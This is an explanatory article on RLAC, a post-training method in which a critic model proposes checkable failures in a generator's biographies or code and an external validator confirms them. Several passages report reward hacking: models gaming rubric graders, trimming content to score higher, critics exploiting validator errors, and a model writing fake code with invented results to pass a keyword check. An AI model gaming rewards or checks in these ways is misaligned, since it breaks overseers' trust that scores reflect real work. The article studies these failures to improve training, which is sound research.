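# Training language models against failures proposed by a critic and confirmed by an external check

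## How one round of training works

Training against a critic is a way to improve a language model on tasks that have no single right answer to check its output against, such as writing a biography or a program. One model, the **generator**, writes several candidate outputs for the same task. A second model, the **critic**, reads each output and names one specific way it is likely to be wrong. A check outside both models, such as looking up a fact in an encyclopedia or running the program, then determines whether the critic is right, and both models learn from the result. The method is part of post-training, when developers adjust a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The fullest version is in *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests the method on short biographies and Python functions.

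### The canvas problem

In one programming problem, the generator has to write a function that imitates a drawing application. The canvas is a grid of pixels, each either 0 (empty) or 1 (filled), and the function has to resize it, fill it or clear it. Resizing should change the width and height and fill any new area with empty pixels. The fill and clear branches of the generator's function look correct, but the resize branch returns a new grid of zeros in the requested size, so anything already on the canvas is lost.

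Wu and colleagues show how the critic responded to this function before and after training. Before training, it listed some typical boundary cases (an empty canvas, zero or negative dimensions) and proposed a test that resizes an empty canvas to 2 by 2. After training, it pointed out that the code never copies the old pixels into the new grid, and proposed resizing a completely filled 2 by 2 canvas to 3 by 3. Working through the code by hand gives the grids below, assuming a correct program keeps the old drawing in the top-left corner.

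| Test | Correct program returns | Generator's function returns | Verdict | Reward goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty canvas, resize to 2 by 2 | `[[0,0],[0,0]]` | `[[0,0],[0,0]]` | 1 (pass) | Generator |
| Full 2 by 2 canvas, resize to 3 by 3 | `[[1,1,0],[1,1,0],[0,0,0]]` | `[[0,0,0],[0,0,0],[0,0,0]]` | 0 (failure confirmed) | Critic |

The first test uses an empty canvas, so a program that loses the drawing gives the same result as one that keeps it. The generator therefore receives the reward even though its program still has the bug, which only the second test detects.

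Each of these tests is a **failure claim**, in which the critic proposes one thing wrong with the output that is narrow enough for something outside the model to check. In a biography, the failure claim is one allegedly false statement. (Wu and colleagues call it a "rubric" or "criterion".) The **validator** is the external check, which returns 1 if the output passes and 0 if the failure is real. For code, the validator runs the critic's test on a reference solution to obtain the expected output, runs it again on the generator's function, and compares the two. The critic is instructed to supply only the input, not an expected output, so it cannot win by asserting a wrong one. The verdict still depends on the reference solution. If that program had also wiped the canvas, the two outputs would have matched and the faulty function would have passed.

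A **round** is one cycle of writing outputs, proposing failures, checking them and updating the models. In the code experiments, the generator writes eight functions for each problem and the critic proposes two tests for each function. The verdicts are then used to build **preference pairs**, each consisting of two outputs for the same input with one marked as better. A pair for the generator contains a function that passed and a function for the same problem that failed. A pair for the critic contains two failure claims about the same output, one confirmed and one not. If a single critic had proposed both canvas tests, the 3 by 3 test would be preferred and the 2 by 2 test rejected.

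A weak critic can make the generator worse, as well as waste a check. The faulty canvas function passes the 2 by 2 test, so it can be chosen as the better half of a pair, and training then pushes the generator towards the bug.

### Learning from preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, building it up one word or word fragment at a time. Training on preferences shifts these probabilities so that the preferred text in a pair should become more likely relative to the rejected one. Nobody has to score either text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a setting in which people read two answers and say which they prefer. In RLAC, the validator's verdict replaces that human choice.

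Wu and colleagues train both the generator and the critic with **direct preference optimisation** (DPO). Before DPO, developers usually took human choices between pairs of outputs and fitted a **reward model** to them, which gives an output a single score. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs, with a single classification loss.

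DPO measures how much more or less likely each text has become than under the **reference model**, a frozen copy of the model in training. Suppose the generator could write only two functions for the canvas problem, a correct one and the faulty one, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the probabilities after some training are 0.9 and 0.1, the correct function is now 1.8 times as likely as under the reference model, and the faulty one is a fifth as likely.

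**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) condenses such shifts into one number. It is the average, over the texts the trained model would write, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old:

$$0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$$

The value is zero when nothing has changed and has no upper limit. It measures how far the model has moved, regardless of direction. A generator that had moved the wrong way, to 0.1 for the correct function and 0.9 for the faulty one, would also have a value of 0.37.

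Developers usually try to keep the KL divergence small. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a reward model is accurate only on texts resembling those it learned from, so its scores mean little when the model being trained produces very different texts. The limit also preserves variety, since without it the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. KL divergence is only a rough measure of how much a model has changed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using it to compare different training methods, and note that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding very little KL divergence.

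### Why check one claim instead of all of them

A free-form output has to meet many requirements at once. For example, every statement in a biography should be true, and a function should work on every valid input. Wu and colleagues count an output as correct only if it meets all of its requirements. They compare three ways of turning this rule into a training signal, using a biography of Michael Jackson as the example.

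**Exhaustive checking** splits the biography into separate factual statements and looks up every one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed the standard procedure in *FActScore*. Their measure, FactScore, is the share of statements supported by a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The biographies they collected from three commercial systems contained between 26 and 41 statements on average, and human checking cost $4 per biography. An automatic version came within 2% of the human scores and removes most of the expense per statement, but it still has to check every statement. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) applied DPO to factual writing in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. FactTune-FS, the version of their method that Wu and colleagues compare against, also checks every statement this way.

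Wu and colleagues count about 17 statements in a four-sentence biography and about 30 in an eight-sentence one. They train on biographies of 120 people and sample ten for each person, so checking every statement in one round of eight-sentence biographies takes about 36,000 lookups.

Splitting can also distort the score. Wu and colleagues show that one sentence calling Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor can be split into as many as seven statements, six of which overlap, including "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer" and "is a renowned Hong Kong singer". Each statement counts separately, so the same claim is counted several times. For code, the approach fails earlier because there is no complete list of cases to check. The canvas function accepts grids of any size and any new dimensions, but a fixed set of tests covers only the cases its writer thought of.

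A reward model, by contrast, scores the Jackson biography without looking anything up. This takes little compute, but it encourages **reward hacking**, raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in a simulation where one fixed reward model stood in for human judgement and the language model trained against an imitation of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their result as true reward first rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declining. The same rise and fall occurs in direct preference training, which uses no reward model, so switching to DPO does not by itself prevent the decline.

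More detailed grading helps somewhat. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) replaced the single score with a list of criteria for each question. A grading model ticked the criteria each answer met, and three stronger models then re-marked the answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the newly earned ticks early in training and 65% by the end. Often, the answer had met only one half of a criterion that asked for two things. With a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not climb.

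RLAC checks only the statements its critic selects. The critic picks one statement in the Jackson biography that is probably false, and the validator looks it up. If the statement is false, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. In the experiments, the critic picks four statements per biography, so each round takes 4,800 lookups instead of 36,000. The critic is a learned model and can be as wrong as any reward model, but it is rewarded only when the validator confirms that the statement is false.

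As the canvas example showed, checking fewer statements makes a pass weaker evidence. A pass here means only that the critic failed to find a false statement, whereas under exhaustive checking it would mean that the knowledge source supports all thirty. The generator can therefore still earn reward by making mistakes the critic overlooks. The reason for training the critic too is that, over several rounds, the generator can learn which mistakes an unchanging critic misses.

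### Origins

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) improves an image-producing network, the generator, by training an opponent alongside it. The opponent, called the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. The paper compares the two to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to get better. It also warns that they must stay in step, because a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator may start producing the same few images. The generator's reward is the discriminator's own estimate of whether an image is real, and no external check corrects that estimate.

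*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses an opponent for a different purpose, to make image classifiers harder to fool. For each training image, a search procedure looks for the tiny change to the pixels that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered image. Wu and colleagues cite this work for their own objective, which also trains against the worst case. RLAC can't use the same search, because that search follows the classifier's gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels increases the error fastest. A failure claim is a piece of text and the validator is a lookup or a program run, so there is no gradient to follow, and RLAC has to train a language model to do the searching.

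Critics that write out their objections come from research on human oversight, which is concerned that people will miss flaws in outputs too difficult for them to judge unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out errors in summaries, and people with access to these critiques found about 50% more flaws. They reasoned that confirming a bug someone has named is easier than finding one, which is also why RLAC can use a simple validator. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the approach to program code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and then ranked the critiques, and the researchers had to watch for critiques describing bugs that did not exist. In both projects a person decided whether an objection was sound.

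*V-STaR* uses the most similar training technique. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a generator write many solutions to mathematics and programming problems, then used known answers or existing tests to sort the correct solutions from the incorrect ones. They fine-tuned the generator on only the correct solutions and used DPO to train a verifier on every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. Both models improved over several iterations. The verifier is used only after training, to rank the generator's candidate solutions and pick one. It does not identify specific errors, and its judgements are not used to train the generator.

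RLAC combines the joint training used in adversarial networks with the specific, checkable objection from the oversight work. An external validator makes the decision that a person used to make, and both models are trained with DPO. Other systems that pit language models against a trained opponent appeared at around the same time. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes several, including one that trains a composer of mathematical problems together with a theorem prover. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts RLAC to questions about social understanding, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the validator.

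## Stating the goal as a game between generator and critic

Wu and colleagues' rule is that a correct output must pass every check. To turn this rule into a training objective, they rewrite it in steps until each output needs only one check, which the critic chooses.

### From every check to the worst one

Write $s$ for the task, $a$ for the generator's output, $C(s)$ for the set of all checks that apply to the task, and $R(s,a,c)$ for the validator's verdict on check $c$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Multiplying all the verdicts together gives 1 if the output passes everything and 0 if it fails even once. The goal is to find the generator, written $\pi^g$, with the highest average product:

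$$\max_{\pi^g}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^g(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\prod_{c\in C(s)} R(s,a,c)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and over the outputs the generator writes for them. The product is always 0 or 1, so its average is the probability that an output is fully correct.

When every verdict is 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest verdict:

$$\prod_{c\in C(s)} R(s,a,c) \;=\; \min_{c\in C(s)} R(s,a,c)$$

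The faulty canvas function, for example, got a 1 on the empty canvas and a 0 on the full one, so both the product and the minimum are 0. Taking the minimum turns the problem into a search for a failing check, because a single one is enough to make the result 0. This doesn't save work by itself, since finding the smallest verdict could still mean running every check.

The last step gives that search to the critic, written $\pi^c$, which reads the task and the output and assigns a probability to each possible check. If some check fails, the critic can put all its probability there and bring the average verdict down to 0. If none fails, the average is 1 whatever the critic picks. The lowest average any critic can reach is therefore exactly the minimum, and the goal becomes

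$$\max_{\pi^g}\,\min_{\pi^c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^g(\cdot\mid s)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi^c(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

This works only because the critic sees the output before choosing. Suppose the generator writes two biographies of the same person equally often, one with the wrong birth year and the other with the wrong birthplace. Neither is correct, so the true value is 0. A critic given only the person's name could not tell which detail to check, so it would find the error half the time, giving a value of 0.5. A critic that reads the text can check the year in one and the birthplace in the other, giving the correct value of 0.

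Wu and colleagues state that the new problem has the same solution as the original one, provided that the critic can find any failure in any output and the validator is always right. No trained critic can find every failure, but a weaker critic can only make the generator look better than it is, because an average of verdicts can't be lower than the smallest of them. As long as the validator is right, the pass rate during training is an upper limit on the share of fully correct outputs.

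### A text with three errors and a text with one

A biography with 30 statements, three of them false, is close to what the larger of Wu and colleagues' two generators writes after training. Its eight-sentence biographies then average 24.33 true statements and 3.03 false ones.

A critic that picks a statement at random lets the text pass with probability 27/30, or 0.9. This is also the text's FactScore, so random picking gives the same average reward as checking every statement. It needs only one lookup, but the reward is much noisier. A perfect critic always picks a false statement, so the text never passes. A critic with a **hit rate** of 40%, meaning that the validator confirms 40% of its failure claims, lets the text pass with probability 0.6.

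Now suppose only one of the 30 statements is false. The random critic passes this text with probability 29/30, or about 0.97, and the perfect critic still never does. The middle critic's result depends on how it finds errors. If we make the simple assumption that it is six times as likely to pick any given false statement as any given true one, its hit rate is 40% when there are three errors, since 18/(18+27) = 0.4, but only 6/(6+29), or about 17%, when there is one.

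| Critic | Passes text with 3 errors | Passes text with 1 error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Six times likelier to pick a false statement | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A preference pair needs one text that passes and one that fails. With one check per text, the random critic produces such a pair 13% of the time and the middle critic 43%. The perfect critic never does, so it can't rank the two texts even though one has a third as many errors as the other. When the random or middle critic does produce a pair, it favors the better text about 76% of the time with either critic. Under this assumption, a more skilled critic yields more pairs up to a point, but the pairs are no more reliable.

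A perfect critic becomes useful once the generator sometimes writes flawless texts. If each of a text's 30 statements is true with probability 0.9, independently of the others, about 4% of texts are flawless, and a batch of ten contains at least one about 35% of the time. Wu and colleagues' generator starts with a FactScore of 0.653. At that rate, the chance that all 30 statements are true is about three in a million, so a perfect critic would fail almost every text.

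Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained on an all-or-nothing reward of this kind without a critic. A grading model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the answer scores 1 if it contradicts none of them and 0 otherwise. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (**GRPO**), a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled output against the average of its group. They did not use DPO because, they explain, this reward makes building its training data inefficient. GRPO doesn't need pairs, but it too gets no signal if every answer in a group has the same score.

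The number of failure claims also affects how strict the game is. If a random critic picks four different statements and the text must pass all four checks, a text with three errors passes with probability 0.64 and a text with one error passes with probability 0.87. Four random picks are therefore almost as strict on the text with three errors as one pick by the critic with the 40% hit rate. Wu and colleagues warn that if there are too many claims per output, too few outputs pass, which leaves fewer pairs for training the generator.

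### Why the objective rewards saying less

The objective penalizes errors but ignores how much a text tells the reader. A biography with five safe statements gets the full score, while one with 29 true statements and one false one gets nothing. If every statement has a 95% chance of being true, a text with five statements is flawless 77% of the time and a text with 30 only 21% of the time. The generator can therefore score higher by writing less. FactScore would average 0.95 for both lengths, but it also rises when the generator leaves out the statements it is least certain about.

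Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that FactScore measures precision, so an answer consisting of one correct fact gets the same perfect score as an answer consisting of 50. They tested several rewards on an eight-billion-parameter model and had a stronger model judge how often the trained model's answers were better than the original's.

| Reward used in training | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model (%) |
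|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and beating the original answer | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Training on precision alone did not shorten the answers here, perhaps because the formula divides the number of supported claims by the total plus one. Five out of five scores 0.83 and 29 out of 30 scores 0.94, so the formula favours the longer text. The answers did get worse by drifting off the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding the number of supported claims made the drift worse, and only the comparison with the original answer brought the preference rate above 50%.

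The reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used is closer to RLAC's objective, and it did shorten the text. Their model's biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything the model dropped was false. The result depended on how heavily training penalised KL divergence. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers, but at 0.003 its answers stayed informative.

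RLAC's max-min formula has no such penalty. In practice, DPO's reference model has a similar effect, and Wu and colleagues tell the generator to write exactly four or eight sentences. That sets the number of sentences but not how much each one contains. In a run where the critic stayed fixed while the generator trained, the number of true statements per biography fell from 19.62 to 17.77 even as FactScore rose.

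The more direct remedy is to make completeness one of the checks. If $C(s)$ includes "gives the birth year" and "names the best-known works", a biography that leaves them out fails. Tests for code already do this, since a canvas function without a resize branch fails the first resize test. In RLAC's biography task, the critic cannot object to omissions, because it has to point to a false claim in a numbered sentence, and the validator first confirms that the sentence contains that claim.

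*Eat Your Precision* (2026) finds that models also exploit completeness checks, in this case rewards based on recall, which measure how much of a list of criteria an answer covers. To counter this, it also requires each part of the answer to be necessary and factually correct. Checks for biographies would likewise need to penalise padding as well as omissions.

### Why training may not reach the equilibrium

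The max-min formula describes an end state, a generator that does as well as possible against the strongest critic. In game theory, a pair of strategies is an **equilibrium** if neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Wu and colleagues update the two models in turn and expect a robust generator "upon convergence", but they do not prove that training converges.

An unlimited critic could pick a false statement whenever there is one. That is the best strategy against every generator, so the critic would never need to change. A real critic learns from the errors the current generator makes. If the generator often gets dates wrong, the critic learns to check dates. The generator may then make fewer mistakes with dates and more with places, so the critic learns to check places. By then it may have become worse at checking dates, and the old errors can return.

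Players who take turns can go in circles even in very simple games. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) gives an example in which one player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ large and the other chooses $y$ to make it small. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. On each turn, the first player adds half of $y$ to $x$, then the second subtracts half of the new $x$ from $y$. Starting from $(x, y) = (35, 35)$, they move to (52.5, 8.75) and then to about (56.9, −19.7), and they keep circling the equilibrium without ever settling there. If both move at the same time, they spiral away from it.

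In many such games, the average of all the strategies played converges even when the latest strategy does not. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls this the classical result for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It also notes that the latest strategies can cycle or even become chaotic. *GARIP* (2026) points out that developers who train competing agents with deep reinforcement learning keep the latest network rather than an average. To use the average strategy in RLAC, a developer would have to store the generator from every round and pick one at random for each request.

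Some learning rules make the latest strategy converge. Optimistic methods give extra weight to the most recent feedback, which in effect anticipates the opponent's next move. Regularisation pulls each player towards a reference strategy, but it also changes the game, so the players reach the equilibrium of the altered game unless the pull fades over time. A KL penalty that keeps biographies informative also changes the game in this way.

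These guarantees rely on payoffs with a simple mathematical form, which neural networks lack. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, studied more general games and found that standard methods can get trapped in cycles that contain no solution. Their results also cover methods that update the players in turn, or update one player several times for each update of the other. They analyse gradient steps on one shared objective, whereas RLAC trains each model on its own DPO loss, so the results suggest that RLAC could fail but don't prove that it does.

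*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest theory for language models. The critic in its method, SPAC, is a scoring function instead of a model that writes objections. Each round, the critic is fitted to a fixed set of preferences between answers while scoring the current model's answers as poorly as possible. SPAC uses no external check. The paper proves that SPAC approaches the best possible model as the amount of data and the number of rounds grow, assuming that the critic can represent the true reward and that the data cover the kinds of answers the best model would give.

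Even then, the theorem applies to a model chosen at random from all rounds. The experiments instead test each round's model separately, and they also change part of the loss for numerical stability. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 60.10 to 63.05, then 64.35, then 64.47 over three rounds. Ji and colleagues take the small final gain and a loss near zero as signs that training had almost converged, though a benchmark score can level off for other reasons.

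Related work studies games in which a language model competes against itself to write the preferred answer. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves convergence only for the average of the models produced during training. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) prove convergence for the latest model, but EGPO's algorithm is designed for a model that stores a separate adjustable value for every possible answer, which no real language model does. None of these games has a critic whose claims an external validator checks, so their theorems do not apply to RLAC.

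*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) shows what can go wrong in practice. It alternates between training a language model to score well with a reward model and training the reward model to score GPT-4's answers above the language model's. KL constraints limit how far both models drift. Without the constraint on the reward model, its accuracy at predicting human preferences fell from about 67% to 57%, too low to be useful for training. Continuing to train the previous round's reward model gave the best language model in the second round but failed in the third, while starting with a fresh reward model each round kept producing improvements. RLAC also carries its critic over from round to round, but the validator's verdicts can correct the critic's mistakes.

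## Building the external check

Both models learn from the validator's verdicts, so they also learn from its mistakes. Wu and colleagues built one validator for biographies and another for code. Each first checks whether the critic's failure claim is fair, then whether the failure is real.

### Looking up a statement

Wu and colleagues show the critic a biography with numbered sentences and ask it for a reason, the number of the sentence with the clearest factual error, and the false statement in at most eight words. In one example, the sixth sentence of a generated biography called the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The trained critic chose sentence 6 and identified as false the claim that she led the prayer in a major American mosque. Its reason was that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

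The first step is an **entailment test**, which checks whether one text follows from another, in this case whether the critic's statement follows from sentence 6. Without this test, the critic could invent errors. For example, it could falsely claim that the biography says Wadud was born in Paris. Wikipedia would contradict that statement, so the critic would be rewarded and the generator would be penalized for an error it did not make. A statement that fails the test counts against the critic.

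The second step checks the statement using the part of FactScore that searches Wikipedia and returns true or false for a single statement. It can return false for a true statement that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2% gap between automatic and human FactScores is a difference between averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The critic's reward is decided one statement at a time, so the error rate on single statements matters more here.

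### Running a test

For code, the critic writes a function call or program input. As in the canvas example, the validator runs this test first on the reference solution, then on the generator's function, and compares the outputs. If the reference solution crashes or gives no clear output, the test is invalid and counts against the critic. If only the generator's function crashes, that counts as a failure. Neither model sees the reference solution.

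RLAC's critic never states the expected output, so it doesn't first have to be trained to get that output right. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write complete tests, with both an input and an expected output. They call a test sound if a reference solution gives the stated output, and they warn that rewards which ignore soundness encourage reward hacking. Rewarding only sound tests that also exposed a bug was too demanding at first, because their smaller model would have received almost no reward for long periods. They therefore rewarded soundness alone until about 75% of the tests were sound, then required tests to expose a bug as well.

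However, the reference solution may run on inputs that the task does not allow. Given a width of −1 and a height of 2, the faulty canvas function from earlier returns two empty rows, while a reference solution might return an empty list. The problem statement does not specify which is right or whether negative sizes are allowed, but the validator would confirm a failure because the outputs differ. The validator can also wrongly confirm a failure when a task has several right answers. For example, if a function has to return any two numbers from a list that add up to ten, two correct programs can return different pairs.

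*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems in a system that writes tests to break programs submitted to programming contests. The system confirms a failure only if the input obeys the problem's rules, a trusted solution handles it correctly and the submitted program does not. It uses separate software to check inputs and outputs. Before the system uses either checker, a language model tries to make it err. The model gives the input checker illegal inputs and unusual legal ones, and it gives the output checker wrong answers that look right and right answers that differ from the standard one. When an attack succeeds, the model repairs the checker.

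People had to repair the checkers by hand in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on the hardest problems. Expert programmers later inspected 600 of the system's tests and found all of them valid.

### Where the reference solutions come from

Wu and colleagues took their programming problems from AceCode-87K, which has tests but no reference solutions. They had the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write solutions and kept only those that passed the original tests. They report a pass rate of 99.7% for the resulting set, but the solutions could still contain errors that the tests miss.

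The tests also come from a language model, GPT-4o. *ACECODER* (2025), which introduced the collection, describes filtering them against a solution from a stronger coding model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining noise in the tests biases their validator.

Using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to write the reference solutions introduces another bias, because it is also one of the two generators in the code experiments (the other is its base version). A reference solution and a function from the same model are more likely to share a mistake, and the critic then loses even though its test was good. The procedure probably also favors training problems that a seven-billion-parameter model can already solve, since each problem needs at least one solution that passes.

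Wu and colleagues repeated the training with reference solutions from GPT-4o to rule out the effect of shared mistakes. The average benchmark score was 56.5, against 56.6 with the Qwen solutions and 55.1 before training, so the improvement doesn't depend on taking the solutions from the generator's own model family. The repeat is less informative about errors in the tests, because GPT-4o wrote those as well and could misread a problem the same way in both the tests and the solution.

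Replacing the models with people would not remove every error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. One of them found that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming exercises.

### Why a critic magnifies the validator's errors

A validator can make two kinds of mistake. A **false pass** misses a real failure, and a **false failure**, or false alarm, confirms a failure that isn't there. (Research on the subject usually calls these false positives and false negatives.)

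False failures are especially harmful in RLAC because the critic earns the same reward for a wrongly confirmed failure as for a real one. Training therefore pushes it toward whatever claims the validator tends to confirm.

Suppose a biography contains 30 statements, all of them true, and the lookup wrongly fails 5% of true statements. The chance that all 30 would survive a lookup is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

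so there is a 79% chance that the lookup would wrongly fail at least one. A critic that can find such a statement wins against a flawless text. The table shows how much this depends on the critic's skill.

| Validator's false-failure rate | Flawless text fails: one random pick | Four random picks | Critic that finds any wrongly failed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 79% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 26% |
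| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent across statements and that the same statement always gets the same verdict. If the verdict changed at random with every lookup, the critic could not learn where errors occur, and each statement it picked would have the same 5% risk of a wrong verdict. But a gap in Wikipedia gives the same wrong verdict every time, so the critic could learn, for instance, that statements about a person's early jobs often lack support. The generator would then learn to leave those details out, even when they are true.

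False failures also mean that the share of fully correct outputs can be higher than the pass rate. With the 5% error rate above, only 21% of biographies might pass even if all of them were fully correct.

One possible remedy is to confirm a failure only if two sources agree. If each source wrongly failed 5% of true statements, independently of the other, both would fail 0.25% of them, and the 79% would fall to about 7%. The real improvement would be smaller, because two encyclopedias are likely to leave out the same obscure facts. Requiring two confirmations also lets more real errors through.

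Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, apply the limit to whole outputs instead of single claims. In their system, one language model proposes errors in a mathematical solution, and another judges whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate it. One confirmed error is enough to reject the solution, so the solution's score is the highest probability that any one of the proposed errors is real and serious. The system rejects solutions that score above a threshold, which is chosen so that no more than a set share of valid solutions are rejected.

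A strict limit on the share of valid solutions rejected can prevent a system from rejecting invalid ones. On a set of competition problems, the system could reject 70.4% of invalid solutions with a limit of 5%, but none with a limit of zero. After Nie and colleagues trained the judging model to tell serious errors from minor or imaginary ones, it could reject 85.8% of invalid solutions without rejecting any valid ones.

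### What random labels do

Wu and colleagues also used RLAC to train the smaller of their two biography generators with random labels in place of the validator's verdicts. The generator's FactScore ended at 0.607, compared with 0.619 for the untrained model and 0.817 with the real validator.

The drop of 0.012 is too small to show that random labels do harm, because the scores had a standard deviation of 0.016 when Wu and colleagues ran the full method three times. With random labels, the generator failed to improve. Wu and colleagues call this condition a "noisy validator", but random labels carry no information, so the experiment is little evidence about a validator that is right 95% of the time.

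Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why random labels are a special case. They describe a check by how much more often it passes correct outputs than faulty ones:

$$J = P(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct}) - P(\text{pass}\mid\text{faulty})$$

A perfect check has a $J$ of 1 and a coin toss has a $J$ of 0. In a mathematical model of GRPO, the share of correct outputs grows when $J$ is positive, stays the same when it is zero and shrinks when it is negative. Researchers tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted verdicts, and the results changed direction at a $J$ of 0, as predicted.

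When a check is used to build preference pairs from one correct and one faulty output, $J$ is also the probability that it orders the pair correctly minus the probability that it reverses it, as long as its errors on the two outputs are independent. For example, a check that passes 90% of correct outputs and 30% of faulty ones has a $J$ of 0.6. It passes the correct output and fails the faulty one with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and does the reverse with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, a difference of 0.6. A check that passes outputs by coin toss produces each order with probability 0.25, so the correct and reversed pairs cancel out on average.

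### Random and systematic errors

Most real validators are imperfect but better than chance. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the kind of error a check makes matters more than how often it errs. The chance of a **random error** depends only on whether the output is correct. The chance of a **systematic error** depends on some other property of the output, such as its format or a particular word, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid the error. They take this distinction from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), in which Egashira, Vero and colleagues built both kinds of error into a check on arithmetic answers.

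Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used short Python exercises to study random errors in more detail in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. The table gives final scores from the main experiments. The tasks and measures differ between studies, so scores can be compared only within a study.

| Study | Error in the check | Score without error (%) | Score with error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Random, $J$ = 0.3, mostly false failures | 20.8 | 16.0 |
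| Rad and colleagues | Random, $J$ = 0.3, mostly false passes | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Random, all verdicts reversed for 10% of groups | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Random, verdicts reversed for 10% of single outputs | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Systematic, passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 85.6 | 64.3 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Systematic, passes any answer containing "python" | 85.6 | 0.6 |

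Random errors mostly slow learning down. Plesner and colleagues reversed all the verdicts in some groups, where a group is the set of outputs for one problem. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, although given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% could be almost three. Each reversed group reverses the training signal for its problem, but the correct groups outnumber the reversed ones. Reversing the verdicts on single outputs did more damage, though some of those settings had only one or two runs. RLAC checks each output separately, so its random errors are more like the single reversals.

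Rad and colleagues predict that training with random errors eventually reaches the same accuracy as training without them, assuming unlimited training and no KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. DPO's reference model also limits how far the generator can change, so RLAC may not fully recover from random errors either.

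Systematic false passes are more dangerous. When Egashira and colleagues' check accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model wrote fake code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy collapsed. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the word and whether the accompanying behaviour helped or hurt the real task.

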